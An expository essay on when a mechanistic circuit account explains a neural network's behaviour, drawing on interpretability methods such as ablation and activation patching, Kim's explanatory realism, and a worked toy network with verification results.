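# What does it take for a mechanistic circuit account to explain a network's behaviour?

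## What does it mean to say that a circuit explains a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by examining the computation inside them. Researchers often report their results as circuits, which are small parts of a network that they say explain some behaviour of the whole, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Philosophers call what is to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In a circuit explanation, the explanandum is a stated behaviour of a network, and the explanans is a circuit or a set of neurons, along with its state and whatever else the explanation cites. Researchers have fairly exact methods for finding circuits, but they are much less exact about the word "explains", which can stand for several different claims.

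### From text to the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "Anna and Tom went to the bakery, and Tom gave the bread to", a competent model assigns a high probability to "Anna".

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input. Its weights are learned in training and then stay fixed. The smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative numbers into zero). The result is the neuron's activation.

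Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give each available token and brings in a mixture of information in those proportions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, contain the neurons and transform the information at each position separately. Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components take their input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this additive design as central to the field. Apart from a rescaling step, the final total is the input plus everything the components added, so it makes sense to ask how much each one contributed.

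At the end, the network converts the total into one score per token, the logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which yields probabilities. The gap between two logits therefore fixes the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit of "Anna" is 3 higher than the logit of "Tom", "Anna" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. The gap doesn't determine how probable other tokens are, so "the" could still be more probable than either name.

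In the last step, a separate procedure outside the network picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same probabilities. Any randomness in what a user sees comes from this token selection.

### Circuits and interventions

One can draw a network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the paths of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons or features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept and often spread over many neurons.

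For example, suppose the input repeats itself, as in A B C A B, so that C is the natural continuation. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit that Elhage and colleagues (2021) found in a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLP blocks. A "previous-token head" adds to each position some information about the token before it, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, an "induction head" in the next layer gives a high attention weight to that position, copies information about C to the current position and raises C's logit. The two heads and the connection between them form the circuit. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

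Researchers test such proposals with interventions, in which they set a component's activation and let the rest of the network respond. In ablation, they replace the activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs. In activation patching, they replace it with the same component's activation on a different input. For the bakery sentence, a researcher could run the model on a version in which Anna gives the bread away, record one head's activation, and insert it into the run on the original. If the logits shift towards "Tom", that head's activation affects which name the model predicts.

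A researcher can intervene on the circuit and see what breaks, or leave the circuit intact, intervene on everything else and see what survives. In the second case, the researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with reference values, which could be zeros, averages or activations from another sentence. "The circuit alone" therefore always means the circuit plus a choice of reference values. Researchers use interventions like these to score circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, so the scores also depend on that choice.

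### Which behaviour?

"The behaviour" is ambiguous, and later verdicts on circuit explanations turn on which of the following someone has in mind.

- It may be one output on one input: the model gives "Anna" the highest probability after this particular sentence about the bakery.
- It may be a difference between two logits: on that sentence, the logit of "Anna" lies 3 above the logit of "Tom".
- It may be accuracy over a domain, the set of inputs over which someone makes the claim: the model ranks the right name first in 95 of 100 sentences built on the same pattern.
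- It may be a general capacity: the model can tell who receives something, however the text phrases it.

A circuit can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might preserve the average logit difference over a hundred sentences and still reverse the answer in ten of them. It might also give "Anna" a higher logit than "Tom" while some third token has the highest logit of all.

Wu and Barez (2025) object in *Query Circuits* that most existing methods find circuits for a capability, which doesn't explain why the model answered a specific question as it did. Their method traces the flow of information for a single input. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Whether the missing 40% matters depends on what is being explained, since a circuit could fall well short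 of the original score and still put the same answer first.

Claims about a domain have a different weakness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which researchers assemble a dataset to represent a task, then run a procedure that returns one circuit for it. The procedure doesn't check whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. If the model uses one mechanism for half the examples and another for the rest, the circuit may describe neither mechanism well, even if it scores respectably on the whole dataset.

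A network's general capacities extend beyond any dataset to inputs that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label as the influential part of the image explains that output, but not why CLIP relied on labels over objects. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written text, which made the whole pattern of errors easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook think that safety requires this more general kind of explanation.

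The evidence for circuits mostly supports less ambitious explanations. Barez and colleagues note that most discovery methods identify the computation behind one specific token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend an approach from philosophers who study mechanisms in biology, in which the search for a mechanism typically starts by characterising the phenomenon. Without that step, it is unclear what a circuit claim means, so we can't judge whether it is true.

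### Involvement, sufficiency, algorithm

The explanans is ambiguous too. Someone who says that the two heads above explain how the model continues repeated text may mean only that they are involved, so that intervening on them changes the output. A stronger claim is that they suffice, meaning that the behaviour survives when everything else is set to reference values. A still stronger claim is that they carry out a particular algorithm, in which one head marks each position with the preceding token and the other finds the matching mark and copies the token at that position.

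A component can be involved in a behaviour without being sufficient for it. The induction head, for example, cannot produce the behaviour without the previous-token head. A sufficient circuit may also be unnecessary. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways, so a circuit might reproduce a behaviour in isolation even though another pathway would take over if someone removed the circuit.

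Knowing a network's outputs and where it computes them may not tell us which algorithm it uses. For example, a program that adds two digits may count upwards from one of them or look up the answer in a table, and both methods give the same sums. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's.

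*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the three-way difference partly as history. On its telling, researchers first asked whether a network encodes some property, then whether a component causes a behaviour, and then what precise algorithm connects input to behaviour. The questions have certainly become more ambitious. The evidence has not always kept up, and two recent papers give reasons for care:

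- *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that a patch can reproduce an output by way of disconnected and dormant components. The patch really does cause the output. It does not follow that the unmodified model produces the output in that way.
- *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads. A head may matter to a behaviour and contain information that researchers can decode, and this still does not establish the meaningful role that they assign to it. That takes further interventions designed to test the role itself.

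A bold description is not always an overclaim, however. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a paper that claims to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, which is more than ablation and weight analysis establish by themselves. It nonetheless judges the evidence strong, because several groups had replicated the findings, the task was mathematically constrained, and the explanation made specific predictions that could have failed. The wording reflected a convention of the field more than any weakness in the results.

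### What the field says it is after

The circuits programme has aimed to find algorithms since it began with *Zoom In*, an essay of March 2020. In it, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. They studied image recognition, and in one network they found features for car windows, wheels and car bodies, which the network used to detect cars. They argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons. Others then applied the approach to language models, studying induction heads in 2022 and, in 2023, the kind of name-completion task that the bakery sentence illustrates.

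Ayonrinde and Jaburi have since proposed a definition of the field that sets four conditions on the explanations it seeks. They must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the system around it, such as the procedure that picks tokens or any tools that the software can use. Strictly, then, it explains the probability distribution over next tokens, not the word that appears on a user's screen.

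"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to real things. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it has the form of a causal chain, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Heads and weights easily meet this condition. Features are more debatable, because researchers must posit them and then look for evidence that they exist, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

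A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanation by correlation (ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks), by purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) and by general law (a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated). The causal-mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average spacing between them and lengthens the rod.

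*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as falsifiable if it yields testable predictions. The account of the induction circuit is falsifiable because it predicts that the two-layer model will lose much of its ability to continue a repeated sequence if we ablate the previous-token head.

An explanation can fit this definition and still be wrong. Showing that the chain has no gaps also takes more than testing the circuit with reference values in place of everything else. That test leaves out most of the network's actual computation, so the researcher needs a further argument to show that nothing left out belonged to the chain. Researchers also disagree about what the explanation should match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to recover, although they accept that the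 right level of precision depends on what the researcher wants to do. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

The full list of a network's weights and operations determines its output on any input exactly, yet Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that such a description would be useless on its own as an explanation of what the network does in specific contexts. Wu and Barez offer their circuits as explanations even though the circuits leave a good part of the model's performance unrecovered. If both judgements are right, determining the output is not enough to explain it, and may not be necessary. The question is then how a circuit must relate to a behaviour in order to explain it.

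## What does explanatory realism require of an explanation?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim held that an explanation is correct only if the things it describes stand in an objective relation of determination, meaning that one settles, produces or makes a difference to another. Causation is the most familiar case. Kim called this view explanatory realism. It implies that a circuit account that accurately predicts a network's outputs explains the network's behaviour only if the components in the account also determine that behaviour inside the running network, in the way the account describes.

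### Kim's view and its rival

Kim introduced explanatory realism in "Explanatory Realism, Causal Realism, and Explanatory Exclusion" (Midwest Studies in Philosophy, *Realism and Antirealism*, 1988). Suppose that C and E are the statements that events c and e occurred. Taylor (2017), in *Against explanatory realism*, reports Kim's claim that C explains E because c stands to e in "some determinative objective relation R".

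The relation R connects the events, and would do so even if nobody had ever stated C or E. An explanation is correct if it depicts R correctly, much as a belief is true if it depicts the facts correctly. Kim adds that explanations can be more or less accurate, so a circuit account that names the right heads but misdescribes a connection between them could still be partly accurate.

Causation is the obvious candidate for R, but Kim (1994) allowed others, writing in *Explanatory knowledge and metaphysical dependence* that "dependence relations of various kinds serve as objective correlates of explanations".

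The rival view, explanatory irrealism, holds that C explains E because of how the two statements are related within our body of knowledge. For instance, E may follow logically from C, or C may make E unsurprising. The explanation doesn't require any relation between the events that the statements describe.

The bakery sentence shows how the two views can disagree. A gap of 3 between the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" corresponds to a ratio of about 20 between their probabilities. If we know either the gap or the ratio, we can calculate the other. But the network computes the logits first and then the probabilities from them, so a realist accepts that the gap explains the ratio and denies that the ratio explains the gap. An irrealist has to accept both explanations or find some further rule that excludes one.

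Kim's case for explanatory realism starts from causes. Most people think that a thrown rock breaks a window whether or not anyone knows about it, and that this is why "because of the rock" correctly explains why the window broke. Someone who is a realist about causes but an irrealist about explanation has to reject the second claim. On Taylor's account, Kim objected that this combination of views would remove an intuitive connection between causation and explanation.

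Franklin-Hall, in *The Meta-Explanatory Question*, uses "explanatory realism" differently, for the view that at least one standard for correct explanation holds independently of our concepts, knowledge, capacities and interests. A philosopher might demand that every explanation cite real causes, but think this standard is right only because knowing causes helps us control things. That philosopher accepts Kim's requirement but is an anti-realist in Franklin-Hall's sense. In what follows, "realism" means Kim's requirement.

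### What counts as determination

Kim's R is a placeholder, so the requirement has little content until we know which relations can fill it. Taylor collects six features that roughly capture what realists agree on:

- Determination is generative. If a determines b, a is responsible for b.
- It is objective, so it does not vary with the context or with what anyone thinks.
- It is asymmetric. If a determines b, b does not determine a.
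- It is irreflexive, since nothing determines itself.
- It is non-monotonic. If a determines b, it does not follow that a and c together determine b.
- It backs explanation, in that an explanation can succeed by representing it.

Some realists add to this list or dispute parts of it. Kim also takes determination to be transitive, so if a determines b and b determines c, then a determines c.

Non-monotonicity matters for circuits because it distinguishes determination from logical consequence. If an output follows from certain facts about a network, it still follows when we add an irrelevant fact, but the larger set of facts may not determine the output. Suppose two heads determine the next token and a researcher adds twenty idle heads to the proposed circuit. The larger circuit may reproduce the output just as well, but it doesn't follow that all twenty-two heads determine it.

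Causation has the six features, and many realists think grounding does too. Grounding is a non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. In Taylor's example, a ball is disposed to roll down slopes because it is spherical. Similarly, if a model ranks the right name first in 95 of 100 sentences, its accuracy of 95% holds in virtue of the hundred individual results. Those results don't cause the accuracy in the way a head's output causes a change in a logit.

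Realists usually exclude supervenience. The A-facts supervene on the B-facts if the A-facts can't differ unless the B-facts do. A network's outputs supervene on its inputs and weights, because two runs can give different probabilities only if the input or some weight differs. But this is true of every behaviour of every deterministic network, and it doesn't show which weights are responsible for what. Kovacs, in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, quotes Kim's verdict that supervenience is "a 'surface' relation that reports a pattern of property variation". Kim thought the pattern suggests a deeper dependence that might explain it.

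The encyclopedia entry *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)* nonetheless gives supervenience as an example of a non-causal relation that Kim allowed explanations to rest on. Taylor offers a way to reconcile the two. On her reading, Kim thought that supervenience explains nothing on its own but does explain when combined with determination.

A common argument for excluding supervenience is that it has the wrong formal properties. For example, any set of facts supervenes on itself, whereas nothing determines itself. Kovacs replies that we can easily fix this by defining "proper" supervenience, which holds only if A supervenes on B, B does not supervene on A, and A does not supervene on any smaller part of B. He concludes that the formal argument gives no reason to exclude supervenience. He doesn't claim that the fix makes supervenience explanatory, because many relations, such as having a smaller mass than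 something, have the right form and explain nothing.

That concession raises a problem for correlational evidence about circuits. Two heads might both receive a signal from the same earlier component. The first passes the signal on to the output, but nothing later in the network uses what the second writes. Both heads' activations vary with the answer, so a researcher could predict the answer from either, even though only the first helps determine it.

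Realists also exclude identity, because everything is identical with itself and identity holds in both directions. This rules out some explanations that sound informative. Suppose we define an induction head as any head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If we then say that a head copies that token because it is an induction head, we have only repeated the definition. An account of how the head finds the earlier occurrence would be an explanation.

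### How much must an explanation identify?

Realists disagree about how directly an explanation must deal with what determines the explanandum. Taylor calls the more demanding view strong explanatory realism and attributes it to Kim, Paul Audi and David-Hillel Ruben. This view requires an explanation to identify something positively responsible for the explanandum. It doesn't require an explanation to identify everything responsible, which Taylor thinks would be an unfeasibly strong demand.

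According to weak explanatory realism, an explanation needs to give only some information about whatever determines the explanandum, and this information can be negative. David Lewis, who held a version of this view for causal explanations of events, imagined an ambassador who dies at a reception that a CIA agent also attends. If we learn that the agent was there by coincidence, Lewis thinks we have part of an explanation, because we now know that the causal history of the death doesn't include the agent's actions. Brad Skow, who also restricts his view to events, adds information about laws, because laws limit what could have happened, and information about what it would have taken for a specific alternative to happen instead.

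Taylor mentions Elliott Sober's objection to the weak view, that causal explanation becomes trivial if any causal information is enough. A detective who has cleared one of two hundred guests has learned something about the ambassador's death, but few people would say she has begun to explain it.

Realists can state their shared view as one principle, ER: if some propositions explain another, they provide information about things that productively determine something the explained proposition is about. To productively determine something is to bring it about or make it the case, as in causation and grounding.

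Satisfying ER is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window, and a raindrop hits the rock in flight and shifts its path very slightly. The rock would have broken the window on either path. On many accounts of causation, the raindrop is part of the causal history of the breakage, so a report about it satisfies ER, yet the raindrop seems irrelevant to why the window broke.

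The same thing can happen in a network. A head might raise the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" by 2 each. It is then a cause of both logits, but it makes no difference to "Anna" being 3 ahead. Some realists would therefore add that an explanation must cite causes that make a difference to the explanandum. Others would add a condition about what the audience knows or wants to know. Lewis's followers could say that the head does belong to an explanation, though a bad one.

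Both complete and partial accounts of a network can satisfy ER. The full list of the network's weights and operations satisfies it because the list provides information about what determines an output. But ER is only a necessary condition on explanation, so a realist can still agree with Millière and Buckner that the list fails to explain what the network does in a specific context. The circuits of Wu and Barez recover only part of the model's performance, but they can also satisfy ER because they may identify components that are partly responsible for an answer. Even strong realism, in the form that Taylor considers, requires nothing more complete.

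### Explanations that seem to cite no determination

Taylor argues that strong and weak realism are both false. She starts from kinds of explanation that people regularly use in the sciences, the humanities and professions such as law and medicine, rather than from a definition of explanation, and asks whether they all report determination. She thinks that explanations by analogy, rule and reductio ad absurdum do not, and that certain statistical explanations also pose a problem for realism.

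Taylor's main example of an analogy is a furnace that keeps a house at 68°F. Someone explains this to a person who knows nothing about furnaces by comparing the furnace to an agent. The thermostat setting is like a desire, and agents act to satisfy their desires, so the furnace acts to keep the house at 68°F. But no desire determines the temperature. Taylor rejects the reply that the analogy conveys causal information indirectly, because the mechanisms are too different. One involves circulating air or water, and the other involves a brain.

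The analogy can explain the steady temperature even though the mechanisms differ. We learn from it that the furnace adjusts its output to its surroundings to keep to the setting. This is true and causal, and though it is unspecific, so are many good causal explanations, such as "someone threw a rock at it". A false analogy doesn't explain the steady temperature. Comparing the furnace to a roulette wheel fails, for example, because the furnace doesn't work like one in any relevant respect. ER also allows an explanation to include sentences that don't describe a cause but only help the audience see why one is relevant.

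Circuit accounts depend heavily on analogies. Researchers describe heads as looking things up, marking positions or moving names around. A realist can accept this language as long as something in the network corresponds to it. Comparing an induction head to a reader who finds a word in an index and turns to the page implies that the head first matches a token and then retrieves what followed it. The comparison would be false of a model that produced the same answers by another method.

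Explanations that cite rules are a harder case. For example, a footballer had to leave the field because he committed a deliberately harmful late tackle, and under the rules a player who does so must go off. Taylor grants there is also a causal explanation, in which the referee enforced the rule. But she thinks the rule alone can be enough, and that in some contexts the causal details wouldn't improve the explanation. She also denies that rules produce outcomes, or guarantee them as scientific laws do.

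To test this, suppose that the referee never saw the tackle and dismissed the player for something else. The player still broke the rule and had to leave the field, but the rule no longer explains why the player had to leave. This suggests that people who cite the rule normally also imply that someone enforced it, which is too obvious to state. The rule can explain why it was correct to dismiss the player without any causal history. But in that case the rule grounds the correctness of the decision, so the explanation still reports determination.

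The same test applies to language models. The fact that people don't normally give things to themselves explains the answer "Anna" only if something in the network tracks this regularity and helped produce the answer. A model that always favoured the first name in a sentence would also answer "Anna", but the regularity would not explain its answer.

Taylor also discusses statistical rules, with an example from Daniel Kahneman. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and sparsely populated, and so are the counties with the highest rates. She argues that the law of small numbers explains this. Extreme results are more likely in small samples, and these counties are small samples. The law includes nothing about what causes cancer.

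The realist answers that the law removes a puzzle without explaining the distribution. People ask why these counties have extreme cancer rates because they assume that a small population affects cancer. The law shows that no such influence is needed. Kahneman concluded that there is nothing to explain. Similarly, a gambler who always wins in his pink tuxedo may stop wondering about it when he learns that the tuxedo has no effect on the wheel, but he hasn't learned why he won.

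This reply is less secure than the one about football, because it depends on a judgment about what counts as an explanation, and Taylor takes scientists' regular use of statistical rules as evidence for the opposite judgment. The realist has more to say about her other example, the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In its standard form the theorem applies only if the individual results are independent, so using it to explain the results of repeated dice throws conveys that one throw doesn't influence the next, which is causal information. If the dice were rigged and produced a bell curve by accident, the theorem wouldn't explain the curve.

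Reductio ad absurdum explanations explain a fact by showing that the alternative is impossible. Taylor asks why the temperature scale has a lowest point. According to the ideal gas laws, the volume of a gas shrinks in proportion to its temperature and would reach zero at −273.15°C. A colder gas would have a negative volume, which is impossible. The gas laws don't cause the fact that the scale has a lowest point. Taylor also denies that they ground this fact, because she thinks they are better seen as implications of it.

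Realists have several ways to respond:

- They can treat the physical facts that rule out a colder gas as the ground of the fact that no such gas exists.
- They can treat the explanation as causal but very general. It describes a limit on what can happen to any gas as it cools, much as Lewis said that we learn about a star's causal history when we learn that the laws of physics forbid it to collapse further.
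- If the explanation is simply that things could not be otherwise, they can deny that it explains. It corrects someone who thought that there was another possibility, and it invites the question of why there isn't one.

None of these is as convincing as the football reply. The first needs a general theory of what grounds negative facts, the second makes "information about causes" very broad, and the third again denies that an apparently good explanation is one. Networks provide an easier case. A model can't give both "Anna" and "Tom" a probability of 60% because the total would exceed 100%. An operation in the network, the softmax function, enforces this limit, so the explanation does give information about how the network produces its probabilities.

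In the last of Taylor's cases, someone tosses a fair coin twenty times, then another twenty. The first series contains no heads, which has a chance of about one in a million, and the second contains at least one. Taylor stipulates that nothing hidden distinguishes the two series, so the same facts about the coin must explain both outcomes. Grounding can't underlie these explanations if, as most of its defenders think, a ground necessitates what it grounds. Causation can, provided that a cause may leave its effect to chance. She therefore presents the case as a problem for realists, not as a counterexample. Realists can defend ER without solving it, since the solution requires a theory of probabilistic causation. The case is relevant again below, to the question of whether an explanation must guarantee its explanandum.

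Taylor herself favours pluralism, the view that some explanations succeed by giving information about determination and others succeed without it. She rejects the compromise that explanations giving this information are always the most complete, because she thinks it assumes what the realist has to prove. Pluralism would remove the realist's inference that if an account explains something, there must be a determination relation to look for. A pluralist could agree that a circuit account explains a behaviour and still doubt that anything in the network corresponds to the account.

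This dispute matters less for circuits than for absolute zero. A causal process produces a network's outputs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal-mechanistic explanations that refer to real things. Researchers who accept that definition therefore accept Kim's requirement for circuits, even if there are other kinds of explanation.

### Two stories with the same predictions

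Suppose a model puts "Anna" 3 logits ahead of "Tom" in the bakery sentence, and favours the right name by the same margin in every sentence of this type. One researcher proposes that a head finds the name that has occurred only once and raises its logit by 3. Another proposes that a head finds the repeated name and lowers its logit by 3. If the two logits would otherwise be equal, both proposals predict the gap exactly in every sentence, so measuring the gap in more sentences cannot distinguish them.

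If the network lowers the logit of the repeated name, a realist will say that only the second researcher has explained the gap, because the first has described a dependence that doesn't exist. To find out which researcher is right, they can ablate the head and measure the two logits separately. If the logit of "Tom" rises by 3 and the logit of "Anna" doesn't change, the head was lowering the logit of "Tom". An irrealist who cares only about deriving the gap has no reason to run this experiment.

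The first story fails under both strong and weak realism, but the two views differ on other things a researcher might report. In the table below, H is the head that lowers the logit of the repeated name.

| Report about the bakery sentence | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|
| H lowered the logit of "Tom" by 3. | Meets the requirement | Meets the requirement |
| Another head, K, had no effect on either logit. | Fails, because it identifies nothing responsible | Meets it, as negative information |
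| "Tom" would have come out ahead if H had had its activation from a sentence in which Anna gives the bread away. | Fails on its own, because it leaves out what H actually did | Meets it, as information about what the alternative would have taken |
| No head can use tokens that come later in the text. | Fails, because it only states a limit | Meets it, as information about a limit |
| A head raised the logit of "Anna" by 3. | Fails, because it is false | Fails, because it is false |

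The weak requirement is very easy to meet. A researcher who ablated a hundred heads and found that ninety-nine of them did nothing would have ninety-nine pieces of explanatory information before identifying a single component that matters. These results help narrow the search. But when researchers say that a circuit explains a behaviour, they normally mean that they have found the components responsible for it, so the strong requirement is the fairer test of their claim.

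Explanatory realism requires the determination to occur in the network whose behaviour is being explained. When a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit with reference values, the output does depend on the circuit, but in an altered network. The researcher still has to show that the same dependence held in the ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues found patches for which it did not hold, because the intervention created the dependence by working through normally dormant components.

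The explanandum also affects what the circuit must determine. Kim's original account concerns events, and one output on one input is an event. A claim about accuracy over a hundred sentences covers a hundred such events. The accuracy holds in virtue of the individual answers, so the circuit must help determine each answer. If a different mechanism handles half of the sentences, the circuit account describes no real determination for that half, whatever its average score.

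Realism therefore requires a real relation between circuit and behaviour, but does not specify which one. A head can cause a change in a logit, a set of weights can make an output mathematically inevitable, and a hundred answers can together constitute an accuracy score. These are different ways of determining something, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

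## In what ways can a circuit determine an output?

A researcher who says that a circuit determines an output could mean any of four things:

- In modal determination, the output occurs in every possibility of a stated range in which the circuit is in a given state. The circuit's state then fixes the output across that range.
- In logical determination, a statement of the output follows deductively from a description of the circuit.
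- In nomological determination, the output follows from the circuit's state given certain laws.
- In causal determination, intervening on the circuit changes the output.

The four often occur together, so it is easy to offer evidence for one as evidence for another. A network small enough to check by hand shows how they can occur separately.

### A network with sixteen settings

Suppose a network has four hidden units, h1 to h4. An earlier layer switches each unit on (1) or off (0) depending on the input, and the network then computes a score:

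z = 3h1 + 2h2 − 2h3 + h4 − 2

If z is above zero, the network answers "yes", and otherwise it answers "no". On the input we want to explain, every unit except h3 is on, so h = (1, 1, 0, 1). Then z = 3 + 2 − 0 + 1 − 2 = 4, and the answer is "yes".

The units have sixteen possible settings, and seven of them give "yes". A researcher notices that h1 has the largest weight and proposes that h1 alone is the circuit that produces the answer. Does h1 = 1 guarantee "yes"?

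h1 being on determines the output if every other unit is at zero, because the score z is then 1. It doesn't determine the output if the other units can take any values, since the score is −1 when h1 and h3 are on and h2 and h4 are off.

But perhaps no input puts the network in that setting. Suppose h2 switches on when a text contains a name, and h3 switches on when a text repeats a name. Any text that repeats a name also contains one, so if both units detect these features correctly, h3 never switches on without h2. Among the settings that inputs can produce, h1 = 1 then fixes the output as "yes" again.

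| Range of possibilities | Settings with h1 on | Lowest score | Does h1 = 1 fix "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other units at zero | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Reachable settings (h3 never on without h2) | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| All settings | 8 | −1 | No |

When h1 = h2 = 1, the score is z = 3 − 2h3 + h4, which is always at least 1, so the pair guarantees a "yes" whatever the values of h3 and h4. The pair also contains nothing superfluous, since h2 = 1 alone gives a score of 0 when the other units are off.

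Logicians call a condition like this a prime implicant. According to *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), a prime implicant necessarily implies a classification, and no smaller part of it does. To explain a particular decision, it must also be true in that case. For example, h1 = 0 together with h3 = 1 fixes the output as "no" over all settings, but this doesn't explain the output on our input, where h1 is on and h3 is off.

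### Which possibilities count?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* describes "necessarily" in modern modal logic as working like "all". A statement is necessary if it is true in all the possible worlds of some chosen family. Similarly, the claim that a circuit fixes an output is incomplete without the range of cases it covers.

The claim is useful only if the range is neither too narrow nor too wide. If the range contains only the actual setting, then h3 = 0 fixes "yes", and so does every other fact about the network. If the range includes networks with different weights, even the state of all four units may not fix the answer. For instance, changing the weight on h1 from 3 to −3 would give our input a score of −2.

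Between these extremes, one natural choice is the set of states that real inputs can produce. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, study how such limits affect explanations. In their example, a classifier answers 1 when two features, X1 and X2, have the same value. If both are 1, the reason for the answer has to include both. But if X1 can't be 1 unless X2 is, then X1 = 1 is enough by itself, just as h1 = 1 is enough in our network once we exclude the settings with h3 on and h2 off.

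Gorji and Rubin require that the reasons for a decision should not depend on what the classifier would do in impossible cases. This suits someone who only wants reasons that hold in cases that can arise. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know how the classifier works. Consider a second network with the score

z = 3h1 + 2h2(1 − h3) + h4 − 2

In this network, h3 cancels the contribution of h2, whereas in the original it subtracts 2 regardless of h2's value. The two networks have the same score in all twelve reachable settings, but h1 = 1 fixes "yes" over all sixteen settings only in this one. A researcher can detect this difference by forcing h3 on and h2 off, but not by running ordinary inputs.

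Activation patching often creates such unreachable states. Suppose one input gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and another gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Both score 1, so the answer is "yes" each time. If a researcher copies h3 from the second run into the first, the state becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and the answer flips to "no". This is evidence about h3's role in the score, but it doesn't refute the claim that h1 = 1 fixes "yes" on every input the network could receive, because no input produces the patched state.

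Testing a circuit with reference values narrows the range much further, because everything outside the circuit is then fixed at one chosen set of values. If we set the other units to zero, h1 = 1 gives "yes". It also gives "yes" if we set each of them to 0.5, a value none of them takes in an ordinary run. But it gives "no" if the reference values have h2 off and h3 on. The choice of values matters in real models too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit research, reports a circuit that scored 1.00 under patching but 0.24 when everything outside it was set to zero.

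In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how often circuits in small image classifiers fail when the range of inputs widens. Starting from the whole network, they removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit's logits stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's. In one version, they checked this on sampled images, with components outside the circuit set to zero. They then used a verifier, a program that can prove a property for every input in a continuous region, to check whether the agreement held for all slightly altered versions of those images.

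In another experiment, they kept the images unchanged and varied the activations outside the circuit. They used zeros or averages as reference values to find circuits, then tested whether each circuit still agreed with the network across a continuous range of activations that the network could reach. The table gives the share of circuits that passed.

| Image set | Found on sampled images, tested on altered images | Found with zeros, tested on other outside activations | Found with averages, tested on other outside activations |
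|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

A circuit that matched the network on the tested images often stopped matching it on almost identical ones. Hadad and colleagues avoided this by running the verifier before each removal, which guaranteed that every circuit passed its check. For altered MNIST images, the verified circuits had about 16 neurons on average instead of 13, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models, so nobody can yet give similar guarantees for circuits in a leading language model.

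Even these guarantees differ slightly from the fixing we tested in the toy network, where we held h1 on and varied the rest. In the experiment with altered images, Hadad and colleagues let the circuit respond to each image and tested whether its output stayed close to the network's. This provides evidence about how the circuit behaves over a domain. To conclude that the circuit also gives the network's answer, we need to know that its leading logit is far enough ahead that a difference within the tolerance couldn't change which logit is highest.

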